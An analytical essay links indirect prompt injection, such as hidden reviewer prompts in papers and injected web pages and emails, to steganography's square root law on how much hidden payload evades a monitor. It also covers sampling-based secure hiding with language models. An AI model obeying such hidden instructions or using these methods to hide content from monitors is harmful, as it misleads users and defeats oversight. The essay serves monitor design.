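# How much covert instruction can be hidden in data before a monitor notices

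## Hidden instructions, monitors and how a dose is counted

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read outside material. The attacker places an instruction in a web page, email or PDF, and a language model that reads the material follows the instruction, although the model's user did not write it and usually cannot see it. Organisations that run such systems can add a monitor, a program (often itself a model) that inspects the material first and blocks what looks like an attack. How much instruction can get past the monitor appears to be a question for steganography, the study of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. That field has a detailed theory of how large a hidden message can grow before an inspector notices it.

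In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv. It counted 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, ran further searches and found 18. The instructions were in white text on a white background or in microscopic type, so a human reader sees blank paper, but a program that extracts the file's text gets every word. Ten of the 18 papers carried a short command to write a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three supplied an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to admit. The shortest instruction has nine words and the longest about 140.

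Lin rejects some people's defence of the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI, because a trap does not need to favour the author. The organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS did set a trap by hiding instructions in papers under review that would make a model use certain telltale phrases, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reported. Prompts that favour the author have also reached journals, and in November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article that contained them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

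Text hidden from human readers may still be visible to a monitor. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates problem papers, found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny type that exactly matched the colour of the graph. Brown opened the PDF and searched for the word "Ignore". White text is very poor steganography once somebody inspects the file instead of the page. Lin suggests that journals compare the text extracted from a file with the text that character recognition finds in an image of the same page. This check exposes such hidden instructions whatever their wording. For a theory of monitoring, the interesting attacker is one who expects the file to be searched.

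### Why a model obeys what it reads

A language model processes text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. When a user asks for a summary of a document, the request and the document are both in that sequence, in the same natural language. Conventional software is designed to keep code and data separate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that language-model applications blur this boundary, and that delimiters, labels and written warnings help in practice but do not strictly enforce it.

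Developers try to mark the difference with role tags. In a chat system, each stretch of text carries a tag that identifies its source, such as the user or a tool that fetched a web page, and the model should give fetched text no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) attributes the failures to the model treating low-privilege content as though it came from a more privileged role. The paper reports that the degree of this confusion predicts which injections succeed. So the tag is only one of the cues that affect which role the model assigns to the text, and the content can override it.

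An attacker writes an instruction and hides it in innocent-looking content, such as a manuscript. The content is called the cover, and the hidden part is the payload. A monitor inspects the content and passes or flags it. The reading model then processes whatever the monitor passed, and may or may not obey the instruction. The attack succeeds only if the monitor misses the payload and the reading model complies, and a payload that achieves one may not achieve the other.

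### The warden's test

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) introduced the story that steganographers use to describe their subject. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them if one looks like a secret message. Encryption is useless to them because encrypted text is itself suspicious, so their letters have to look ordinary. A passive warden only reads the letters and decides whether they are suspicious, while an active warden also alters them. For example, one twentieth-century censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased.

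The monitor is the warden, the document is the letter and the attacker is Alice. The model that reads the document fits less well as Bob, a conspirator who knows where to look and can share with Alice a secret key that the warden lacks. The model has no prior arrangement with the attacker. It responds to text that it can interpret as an instruction, and a second model acting as monitor can often interpret the same text.

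The warden runs a hypothesis test to decide whether a document is clean or carries a payload. The monitor's false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its miss rate (many papers write "false negative rate") is the share of inputs with a payload that it passes. Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. A miss rate is uninformative unless the false positive rate is reported with it, because a monitor can get a miss rate of zero by flagging every input.

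How well the best possible monitor can do depends on how different clean and injected documents are, and the standard measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words, it is the average amount of evidence per observation against the wrong hypothesis when the other one is true. For a clean distribution P and an injected distribution Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

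where the sum runs over everything the monitor might observe. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Steganographers call hiding that achieves this perfect steganography, and against it no monitor beats guessing.

In an invented example, 5% of the sentences in clean reports are commands, compared with 10% in injected reports, and the monitor looks at nothing else. The divergence per sentence is 0.05·ln(0.05/0.10) + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.017, so one sentence provides almost no evidence. If the sentences are independent, the divergences add up to 0.17 for ten sentences and 1.7 for a hundred. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate is at least 1 − √(D/2), where D is the total divergence. For ten sentences this lower bound is 0.71, so a monitor that flags only 1% of clean reports must miss at least 70% of injected ones, however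 it is designed. For a hundred sentences the bound drops to about 0.09 and no longer limits the monitor much.

In this example the commands make up a constant share of the text, so the evidence accumulates as the report grows. An attacker can hold the total evidence steady by making the commands sparser as the document gets longer. This trade-off produces the square root law, under which the safe payload for imperfect hiding grows with the square root of the size of the cover. A small divergence guarantees that every monitor will make errors, but a particular monitor may catch nothing even when the divergence is large.

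### Five units of dose

"How much instruction" can mean at least five things, and arguments about hidden instructions often slide from one to another.

| Unit of dose | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, tokens or bits of instruction | Nine words in the shortest manuscript prompt |
| Share of the text | Instruction as a fraction of the cover | Nine words in an 8,000-word paper, about 0.1% |
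| Copies | Repetitions within one document | The same sentence in a page's metadata and its footer |
| Attempts | Separate tries at the same target | An author who resubmits with a reworded prompt |
| Documents | Items in a collection that carry an instruction | 18 papers on one preprint server |

When cover texts differ in size, instructions of the same length make up different shares of them. A monitor that reliably catches any instruction above 1% of the text, and nothing below it, lets 80 words through in the 8,000-word paper, enough for most of the manuscript prompts several times over. The same monitor catches the nine-word command in a 200-word email, where it makes up 4.5% of the text. If a monitor instead flags any single instruction of more than fifty words, an attacker can plant five of forty words each. Whether that helps the attacker depends on whether the monitor adds up suspicion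 scores across the document or scores each window, a stretch of text, separately.

Attempts are even harder to handle, because the prisoners' problem has no natural place for them. The warden sees all of Alice's messages and can treat them as one long cover, so that evidence accumulates. A monitor that judges each document separately and keeps no record gives the attacker a new chance each time. If it misses 5% of injected documents, one in twenty gets through on average, and limiting the length of each payload doesn't change that. Scoring twenty documents from the same sender together might expose the attacker. Converting a limit from one unit to another therefore requires knowing what the monitor examines together and what it keeps a record of.

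### How common hidden instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the broadest count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by hand, individually or in groups. Among 1.2 billion URLs from 24.8 million hosts, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million. Adding two more sources raised the totals to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They queried these sources only for pages with suspicious phrases, so the combined totals are useful for describing injections but not for estimating how common they are.

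Here too, the count depends on whether the unit is the injection, the page or the host. One template, an order to tell a story about some topic, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which demands a fixed string repeated indefinitely, appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Blocking two hosts would therefore eliminate the first template but barely reduce the second. A third template occurs 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single site, an average of three to four copies per page.

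The search phrases matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, but 10,674 of these contained no confirmed injection. The false positive rate was very low, at fewer than one clean page in 100,000, yet more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms because real injections are so rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise about 12 million false alarms over the same archive. When Google scanned Common Crawl for similar patterns, most of its naive detections were also harmless, many of them in articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

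About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected are invisible to a person viewing the page. About 70% are invisible because they are in places that browsers do not display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before the page itself. Others are in the body of the page, in text that matches the background colour, sits behind another element or is positioned out of view. Of the 2,939 injections in page elements that the researchers could still find and inspect in January 2026, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible.

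Invisible to people is again a weak sense of covert. The most common carrier is a header field named X-AI, a name that makes its purpose more or less clear to any program that reads it. Not all of these instructions are attacks in the ordinary sense. Some 4,000 are requests that AI systems not reuse personal or copyrighted material, about 3,000 are meant to identify bots, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets. When the study tested a sample on 13 models, the models seldom complied. The most important caveat for the present subject is that a search for known phrases finds only the injections that use them. The study presents its figures as a lower bound and cannot estimate how many injections avoid the usual wording.

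Criminals also use hidden instructions. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a website that posed as documentation for a Python software library. The site used off-screen text and metadata meant for search engines to tell AI agents that they had to buy a three-dollar licence key to fix an error, and it supplied the means to pay. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Zscaler reports that it tested its own agent against the site with 26 models, and that the agent paid when running on four of them. Zscaler sells protection against such sites, and it had given the agent a payment tool with no spending limit, so the result shows that the attack can work but is weak evidence of how often it does. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger sums than the scam asked for, so it is unclear whether any agent outside the laboratory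 ever paid.

### From payload to harm

The central quantity in steganographic theory is capacity, the largest payload that can be hidden while keeping the risk of detection below a chosen level. People who run AI systems care about harm, which depends on how often an injected document passes the monitor and gets the reading model to do what the attacker wanted, and on how much damage each success causes. Does a limit on undetectable payload also limit undetected harm?

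The harm a payload does depends only loosely on its size. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real manuscript prompts and found no clear effect. The model ignored the request to leave out negatives, and the request for a positive review made no visible difference because the model already rated the paper highly without it. By contrast, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, relays an example from the security company Barracuda in which a hidden block in an invoice email told an AI assistant to add to its summary a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The possible loss depends on the size of the invoice, not the number of words in the block.

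Text can cause harm without containing any instruction. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote the abstracts of papers without changing their scientific content. The strongest version succeeded in about 38% of cases and raised one reviewing model's ratings by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale. The altered words count as a payload when measured in bits, as in steganography, but a monitor that looks for instructions would find none. Gal also reports that the changes are hard to tell from ordinary editing.

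For attacks that do use instructions, the risk depends on two doses, measured in the same unit. The first is the largest dose that the monitor cannot reliably detect, given the size of the cover and everything in the monitor's memory. The second is the smallest dose that the reading model follows often enough to matter. If the first is always smaller than the second, a limit on payload also limits harm. But if the reading model needs only nine words and the monitor can miss eighty, the limit may be correct and still not prevent the attack.

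## Deriving the square root law

A limit on hidden payload is most useful if it holds against any monitor, including future ones. Steganographers therefore define security by comparing clean and altered content directly. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2004), Cachin defines a hiding method as ε-secure if the KL divergence D(P‖Q) between clean content P and altered content Q is at most ε. The method is perfectly secure if ε = 0. Barni, Campisi and colleagues explain in *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) that all practical methods of hiding messages in real images are imperfect because nobody knows the images' exact distribution.

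With an imperfect method, every alteration adds some evidence, and ε is the limit on the total. Under the square root law, the number of alterations that fit within this limit is proportional to √n, where n is the number of positions in the cover (pixels, words or sentences). A cover a hundred times as long therefore has room for only ten times as many alterations.

### Why evidence grows with the square of the density

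Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, gives a short derivation for a cover made of n independent bits. A bit can stand for any yes-or-no trait that the monitor checks at each position. In the earlier example of reports that contain commands, the positions are sentences and the bit is 1 if the sentence is a command. Let p be the probability of a 1 in clean content, which was 0.05 in that example. The attacker replaces each position with probability b, and a replacement is 1 with probability q. In altered content the probability of a 1 is therefore p + b(q − p), and the divergence for one position is

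D₁ = −(1 − p)·ln(1 − b(q − p)/(1 − p)) − p·ln(1 + b(q − p)/p).

For small b, the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 works for both logarithms. Their leading terms are b(q − p) and −b(q − p), which cancel. The squared terms add up to

D₁ ≈ b²·I/2, where I = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

The law comes from this cancellation, which also occurs in data other than bits. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero when b is zero. If it varies smoothly with b, its slope is therefore zero at that point, and it grows with the square of b when b is small. An attacker who halves the density of alterations cuts the evidence at each position to a quarter.

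The quantity I is the Fisher information, which here measures how conspicuous one alteration is. It equals the squared shift that the alteration causes, divided by the natural variance of the trait. If every alteration has a trait that half of all clean positions also have (p = 0.5, q = 1), I is 1. If the attacker inserts commands into reports where 5% of sentences are already commands, I is 19. For a trait that appears at one clean position in a thousand, I is 999.

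Because the positions are independent, their divergences add up, and the total is

D ≈ n·b²·I/2.

To keep the total at ε while n grows, the attacker has to shrink b as 1/√n. The expected number of altered positions is k = n·b, so the budget allows

k = √(2ε·n/I).

The approximation is accurate only when alterations are much rarer than natural occurrences of the trait. For commands inserted at b = 0.01, the formula gives a divergence of 0.00095 per sentence, and the exact value is 0.00085. When insertions double the share of commands from 5% to 10%, as in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.026, and the exact value is 0.017.

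### How many alterations are safe

A budget in units of divergence means little to someone who runs a monitor and thinks in error rates. The link is the total variation distance V, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the best possible test, the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to exactly 1 − V. In terms of V, Pinsker's inequality is V ≤ √(D/2), and substituting the total divergence gives

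V ≤ (b/2)·√(n·I).

Suppose the attacker wants V to be at most 0.1. Then b can be at most 0.2/√(n·I), and the number of altered positions at most

k = 0.2·√(n/I).

With I = 1, a monitor's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.9 for 20 alterations in 10,000 tokens (0.2% of the text) or 200 in 1,000,000 tokens (0.02%). A monitor that flags 1% of clean documents must therefore miss at least 89% of altered ones.

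The safe number of alterations falls quickly as they become more conspicuous. For inserted commands, with I = 19, it is between four and five in 10,000 sentences and about 46 in a million. For the one-in-a-thousand trait, it is 0.6 in 10,000 positions, so even one alteration exceeds this level of risk. If clean content never has the trait, I is infinite and a single alteration reveals the attacker. Filler excludes that case from the theorem, but a monitor designer would want to find as many such traits as possible.

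The safe number grows with the amount of content because the number of commands in clean content varies by chance, and that variation grows as √n. A clean report of 10,000 sentences contains 500 commands on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. Four or five extra commands shift the count by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. In a million sentences, the average is 50,000 and the standard deviation is about 218, so the 46 safe commands also shift the count by a fifth of a standard deviation.

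The bound covers every monitor that observes only this trait, even one given the exact values of p, q and b. For a monitor that also observes word order or punctuation, I is different, and the same alterations may be much easier to catch. The derivation also assumes a passive warden.

### Catching an attacker who exceeds the limit

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on V, so it can prove only that an attacker is safe. A large bound doesn't show that the attacker is unsafe, since V itself may still be small. Proving that an attacker who makes many more than √n alterations gets caught requires constructing a monitor that detects them.

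Filler's monitor counts the ones. A clean document has n·p ones on average, and altering it shifts that average by n·b·(q − p). The monitor sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, so it errs only when chance moves the count by more than half the distance between them. By Chebyshev's inequality, the false positive rate is at most 4/(n·b²·I), and the miss rate has nearly the same bound. If b shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, n·b² grows without limit and both error rates fall to zero. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) uses Hoeffding's inequality in the same argument and gets error rates that fall exponentially.

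This proves that a good monitor exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor an organisation has installed is good. The counting monitor requires knowing which trait to count and how common it is in clean content. Filler assumes that the warden knows the whole distribution of clean content, but adds that the law applies once the warden can build a detector that does better than guessing.

What happens to an attacker who stays exactly on the √n curve? Filler shows that, for small b and large n, the performance of the best test depends on one number, d = b·√(n·I). It is the distance between clean and altered content measured in standard deviations of the test score. The share of altered documents that the monitor catches is Φ(d − z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the threshold that gives the chosen false positive rate (2.33 for a rate of 1%). With I = 1, the formula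 gives these values:

| Altered positions in 10,000 | Altered positions in 1,000,000 | Share caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 37% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 400 | 4,000 | 95% |

At 20 alterations in 10,000, the best monitor catches 1.7% of altered documents, barely more than the 1% of clean documents it flags by mistake. The upper bound from Pinsker's inequality was 11%, so the earlier safe numbers are cautious. The attacker's chance of escaping detection falls gradually, from good at 100 alterations to very poor at 400, so the capacity depends on how much risk the attacker will accept.

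An attacker who instead keeps a constant share of the text, say 0.2%, moves down the table as the document grows. The monitor catches 1.7% of such documents at 10,000 tokens and 37% at a million. At ten million tokens, d is above 6 and the monitor catches almost all of them.

This derivation assumes that the monitor does not know where the alterations are. If it knew the positions, it could ignore the rest of the document, and the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of alterations, however long the document was. In ordinary steganography the secret key hides the positions, and Ker proved that the law holds only if the key's length grows at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key there are too few possible placements, and some monitor can detect with arbitrarily high accuracy even payloads that would otherwise be safe under the law.

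### Why the number of bits grows slightly faster

The law applies to the number of altered positions. They can convey a larger number of bits, because the choice of which positions to alter also carries information.

Matrix embedding, which Crandall introduced in 1998, exploits this. The sender and recipient number seven pixels in binary from 001 to 111, and each pixel's value ends in a 0 or a 1. To read the three-bit message, the recipient combines the numbers of all the pixels that end in 1 by exclusive or, which is binary addition without carrying. Flipping the last bit of pixel 101 changes the result by 101, so the sender works out the difference between the current result and the intended message and flips the last bit of the pixel with that number. If there is no difference, the sender changes nothing. The sender can therefore convey three bits by changing at most one of seven pixels,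 or ten bits by changing at most one of 1,023.

A sender who alters at most a share b of n positions can choose from at most 2^(n·h(b)) patterns, where h(b) = −b·log₂ b − (1 − b)·log₂(1 − b) is the binary entropy. The sender can therefore hide at most n·h(b) bits, and for small b the leading term of this bound is n·b·log₂(1/b). On the square root curve, n·b grows as √n and log₂(1/b) grows in proportion to log n, so the bound is of order √n·log n.

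In the worked example, a sender can place 20 alterations among 10,000 positions in about 2²⁰⁵ ways, so the alterations could carry about 205 bits, or about ten each. In a million positions, 200 alterations could carry about 2,740 bits, or nearly fourteen each. A cover 100 times longer therefore allows 10 times as many alterations and about 13 times as many bits.

A recipient has to run the decoding rule over the whole cover to collect the extra bits. A language model that follows an instruction written in ordinary words does not run a decoding rule, so the number of altered positions is the more relevant count for indirect prompt injection.

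### From a hunch to theorems

Anderson suspected in 1996 that the safe rate of hiding falls as covers grow, because a warden who sees more text can better estimate its statistics. Filler quotes Anderson as adding that "the rate might even tend to zero". By Ker's own account, an empirical study in 2004 suggested that capacity grows more slowly than the cover. Ker conjectured the square root law in 2005 and proved a first version in 2006. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) gives slightly later publication dates, 2006 for the conjecture and 2007 for the proof. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) dispute Ker's priority and trace the law to their own 2005 paper.

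In Ker's first theorem, a sender spreads a total payload M over N cover objects, such as photographs, and a warden examines each one and pools the results into a single verdict on the whole batch. If M grows faster than √N, some pooled detector becomes arbitrarily close to perfect. If M grows more slowly than √N and the sender divides the payload equally, every pooled detector eventually does little better than guessing. Ten thousand objects can therefore safely carry only ten times as much in total as a hundred objects can, so each object can carry only a tenth as much.

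The batch law applies when an attacker plants text in many documents and one monitor combines its scores across all of them, but not when the monitor judges each document alone.

A single image can count as a batch if the analyst cuts it into small blocks. The theorem then requires the blocks to be independent, but neighbouring parts of a photograph are correlated. Filler, Ker and Fridrich relaxed this assumption in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). They modelled the cover as a Markov chain, in which each element depends on the one before it, but still assumed that the sender's alterations are independent.

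The proof needs a monitor that counts adjacent pairs of values, because an alteration can change the frequencies of pairs while leaving the frequency of each individual value unchanged. Filler shows that if the hiding method is imperfect in this model, the frequency of at least one pair must change. Dependence between values in the chain decays exponentially with distance, so distant parts of the cover are almost independent and the count of pairs fluctuates only on the scale of √n. The earlier argument about thresholds then applies. In the part of the proof that shows when hiding is safe, the total divergence is again at most a constant times n·b².

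Vlasov describes a further extension to Markov random fields, in which an element can depend on neighbours in several directions, as a pixel does. Even these models are simpler than a real photograph. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, therefore distinguishes the law as a rule of thumb, which is a robust guide in several areas of steganography, from the law as a theorem, which covers only the models for which it has been proved. The paper aims to bring those models closer to practice.

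### The same limit in radio

Radio engineers derived a square root law from a different problem. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), Alice sends radio signals to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens for any sign of transmission. Bob and Willie both receive the signal mixed with random noise. Alice hides her signal in Willie's noise by transmitting very faintly, rather than by altering an innocent message.

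Transmission power replaces the share of altered positions in this calculation. If Willie's noise has power σ² and Alice transmits at power S, the divergence per channel use is about S²/(4σ⁴), which is again quadratic. Over n uses, Pinsker's inequality gives V ≤ (S/(2σ²))·√(n/2), so Alice has to reduce S in proportion to 1/√n to keep V constant. For a signal this faint, the number of bits each use can carry is proportional to S, so n uses can carry on the order of n·(1/√n) = √n bits.

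To prove the converse, Bash and colleagues give Willie only a simple power meter and no knowledge of how Alice encodes messages. Willie averages the squares of his n readings. The noise in this average shrinks as 1/√n, so with enough readings he can detect any signal whose power declines more slowly than 1/√n. Alice can avoid detection by using a fainter signal, but she then cannot send Bob more than order √n bits without a risk of error that persists as n grows.

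The amounts are tiny by the standards of radio. If Bob and Willie have equally noisy receivers and V must stay below 0.1, the scheme in the paper conveys about 100 bits in a million uses of the channel, and about 10 bits in ten thousand.

The radio law has no log n factor. In images, that factor comes from matrix embedding, which works because the recipient sees exactly which pixels end in 1. Over radio, Bob receives a noisy signal, so Alice has to use up the possible gain on correcting errors. Otherwise the two laws have the same origin, which Bash and colleagues identify as the quadratic behaviour of divergence near zero, with Fisher information as the coefficient.

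Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, extended the result to a general class of discrete channels and calculated the exact constants in front of √n. They require that no random mixture of Alice's signals looks like silence to Willie. Otherwise, Alice could imitate silence perfectly, the radio equivalent of perfect steganography. The law also depends on what Willie knows. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, describe conditions in which uncertainty about the noise lets the payload grow linearly.

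### Tests on real images

Theorems about bits and Markov chains don't show whether real detectors behave this way on real covers. Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested this in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008). They used three real hiding methods for uncompressed images and JPEG files, tried four detection methods, and varied the payload and cover sizes. In the JPEG tests, they kept the payload constant, made it proportional to the square root of the cover size, or made it proportional to the cover size itself. Detection stayed roughly level only when the payload was proportional to the square root.

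Filler reproduces a more direct test from the same experiments. For each JPEG image size, the researchers searched for the largest payload that kept the detector's average error (the mean of its false positive and miss rates) at 10%, and then at 25%. On a graph of payload against cover size with logarithmic axes, a payload proportional to the cover size would give a line with a slope of 1, and a square root law would give a slope of 0.5. The fitted slopes were 0.53 and 0.54.

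The agreement is close, though over a limited range. The covers had about 16,000 to 250,000 usable coefficients, the numbers a JPEG file uses to store an image. Over that range, a payload growing as √n·log n would have a slope of about 0.59, so the measurements lie between the two versions of the law, nearer to the plain square root.

Hiding and detection both improved greatly over the next decade. Vlasov, in a student project at Oxford, repeated the JPEG experiment with newer tools. The hiding method, J-UNIWARD, concentrates its changes in textured areas such as foliage, where they are hardest to notice. The detector was a linear classifier that used 22,510 statistical features of each image, compared with 274 in 2008.

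One set of images had 9,539 photographs that a single Flickr user took with one camera. The other was BOSSbase, a standard collection of 10,000 images from seven cameras. Vlasov cropped the Flickr photographs to ten sizes and the BOSSbase images to eight, then hid payloads sized by four rules: constant, or proportional to √N, √N·log N or N, where N is the number of pixels. All four rules gave the same payload at a middle image size, which Vlasov chose so that the detector would be wrong about 20% of the time. Under the √N rule, the payload in the Flickr set rose from about 11,000 bits in the smallest images to 105,000 in the largest, which have 92 times as many pixels. Under the linear rule, it rose from about 1,700 to 158,000.

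As images grew, detection became less accurate when the payload was constant and more accurate when it grew linearly. Accuracy stayed nearly constant under the other two rules, and was flattest under √N·log N in both image sets. This fits the theory, since modern hiding methods exploit the choice of positions and should gain the logarithmic factor. Even under √N·log N, accuracy fell slightly as images grew, so over this range the hider may have been able to embed a little more than the law allows without making detection more accurate.

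The evidence has weak points. Vlasov made the smaller images by cropping larger ones around the centre, and the centre of a photograph may be easier or harder to hide in than the edges. Each result also comes from a single split of the images into training and test sets. The smallest Flickr images did not fit the trend, and Vlasov treated them as outliers. Under the √N rule, their payload was 14% of the number of pixels, which is too much for the sparse alteration that the derivation assumes. More fundamentally, no experiment can use the best possible detector, because nobody has one. The tests show that the law held for the detectors of 2008 and 2019, but a better detector could lower the safe payload at every size.

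### Measuring the constant

Calculating the safe payload for a particular system requires an estimate of I. Filler proposes comparing hiding methods by their root rate, the payload per square root of the cover size at a given level of risk. The root rate is inversely proportional to √I, so a method that halves I by making its alterations less conspicuous can safely hide about 41% more data.

Filler and Fridrich calculated I for Markov models fitted to databases of raw, JPEG and scanned images. Their comparison included two simple ways of hiding a bit in a pixel. One overwrites the last binary digit of the pixel's value, and the other randomly adds or subtracts 1 when that digit needs to change. When the range of pixel values is large, the second has the best root rate of any method that makes independent changes of at most 1. Both methods alter the pixel by the same amount, so the size of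 an alteration does not determine how easy it is to detect.

Ker estimated I without such a model, by counting how often small groups of pixel values occur in a very large collection of images, which Ker warns requires considerable computing. According to Filler, the two approaches gave comparable results for the two simple methods but differed for some image sets, such as images that had once been JPEG files. Those images contain regularities that the Markov model leaves out.

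For text, the equivalent mistake would be to calculate I from word frequencies when the monitor also reads grammar and meaning. Leaving out anything the monitor can observe usually lowers I and never raises it, so the calculated safe dose is usually too large. With I = 1, the formula allowed 20 alterations in 10,000 tokens. If a fuller description of the text raised I to 100, the formula would allow two.

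## Checking whether the law fits the data being read

Steganographers have proved that the safe payload grows as √n, as √n·log n and in direct proportion to n, depending on the model. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, put the conflict down to disagreement about which steganographic algorithms are realistic, and advise taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt". The theorems do not contradict one another, because they make different assumptions about the attacker and the monitor. Anyone who wants to apply the law to a real system has to check four of them:

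1. The attacker edits a cover that somebody else wrote, and cannot reproduce its distribution exactly.
2. The attacker does not pick positions where the payload would blend in.
3. The monitor knows what clean content looks like and where an alteration could be.
4. Clean content has a distribution that somebody could, in principle, know.

### Who writes the cover

If the attacker's replacements have a trait as often as clean content does (q = p), the Fisher information I is zero and the alterations leave no evidence in that trait. Perfect steganography achieves this for every trait at once, so only the cover's capacity limits the payload.

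Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) give a simple construction in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*. Suppose a source produces symbols independently, all from the same distribution. Alice takes them two at a time. If the source produced "ab", "ba" was equally probable, so she can send the pair in alphabetical order to convey a 0 and in reverse order to convey a 1. A pair such as "aa" conveys nothing, and she sends it unchanged. She doesn't need to know the distribution, and she doesn't need a key if the message already looks like random bits, as encrypted text does.

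With three equally common symbols, two-thirds of pairs can carry a bit, so the method carries a third of a bit per symbol. Longer blocks raise this rate. Alice lists all the arrangements of a block, which are equally probable, and sends the one whose position in the list encodes her message. As the blocks grow, the rate approaches the theoretical maximum, the entropy of the source, which is about 1.58 bits per symbol here. Ryabko and Ryabko extend the method to sources in which each symbol depends on the previous k. Alice then chooses only among sequences that have the same first and last k symbols and contain each run of k + 1 symbols the same number of times as one another.

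Here Alice edits a cover she did not write, and her payload still grows linearly, so the square root law does not apply to every attacker who edits a cover. It applies to those who don't know which changes would leave the distribution intact.

Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, also start from a given cover of independent symbols, and they limit how far Alice may distort it. They use a watermarking code that preserves the frequency of each symbol but may detectably disturb the order. Alice shuffles the cover with a secret permutation, applies the code and undoes the shuffle. Because every permutation is equally likely, no arrangement of the symbols becomes more probable than before, so the result has exactly the cover's distribution. Bob needs the permutation to read the message, so it serves as the key.

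Their capacity is a fixed number of bits per symbol. For a cover of fair coin flips, they show that perfect security does not reduce capacity. A sender who may flip 1% of the bits can hide up to h(0.01), or about 0.08, bits per position. That is up to 808 bits in 10,000 positions and 80,800 in a million, compared with about 205 and 2,740 in the worked example for imperfect hiding.

Wang and Moulin also warn against a looser definition of "perfect", which requires only that the divergence per symbol tends to zero, so the total divergence can still grow without limit. For example, an attacker who altered n^(3/4) positions by an imperfect method would meet this definition, but a good monitor would become almost certain to catch the attack as n grew.

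These constructions suit sources simpler than ordinary prose. Ryabko and Ryabko prove that for some very complex sources, any system whose hidden message grows in proportion to the length of the cover needs a program whose length grows exponentially with the length of the cover. They suspect that natural language and photographs are among these sources, which would explain why it is so hard to hide a message in a given text without making it sound unnatural.

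In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford avoid this difficulty by having Alice sample messages instead of starting from a given text. They assume that, given the conversation so far, she can draw as many innocent next messages as she likes. She and Bob share a keyed function that assigns each possible message a 0 or a 1, and the assignment looks random to anyone without the key. To convey a 1, Alice draws a message and sends it if the function gives 1. Otherwise she draws another and sends that one, whatever its value. Each message carries the right bit about three times in four, so Alice repeats each bit several times and Bob takes a majority vote. All the messages come from the innocent distribution, and a warden who could detect Alice's selection could also tell the keyed function from a random one, which would break the underlying cryptography.

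A faster version hides several bits at once by drawing messages until the function returns the right string. Ten bits take about 1,000 draws, and twenty take about a million. Hopper and colleagues prove that no scheme designed to work on every channel can do much better. Alice can send one block after another, so the total payload grows in proportion to the length of the correspondence.

They also prove that secure hiding requires the ability to sample, and they call the sampler the weakest point of their constructions. A person cannot write a thousand independent versions of the same email, and a real warden would exploit that. A language model can produce them because it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program can draw from those probabilities, go back and draw again. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) uses a model's programming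 interface as a channel that can be sampled this way. A sender who can see the probabilities can also avoid discarding samples. Barni and colleagues describe how this works for images. Alice decompresses her secret message with an algorithm matched to the cover distribution, which produces innocent-looking content, and Bob compresses that content to recover the message.

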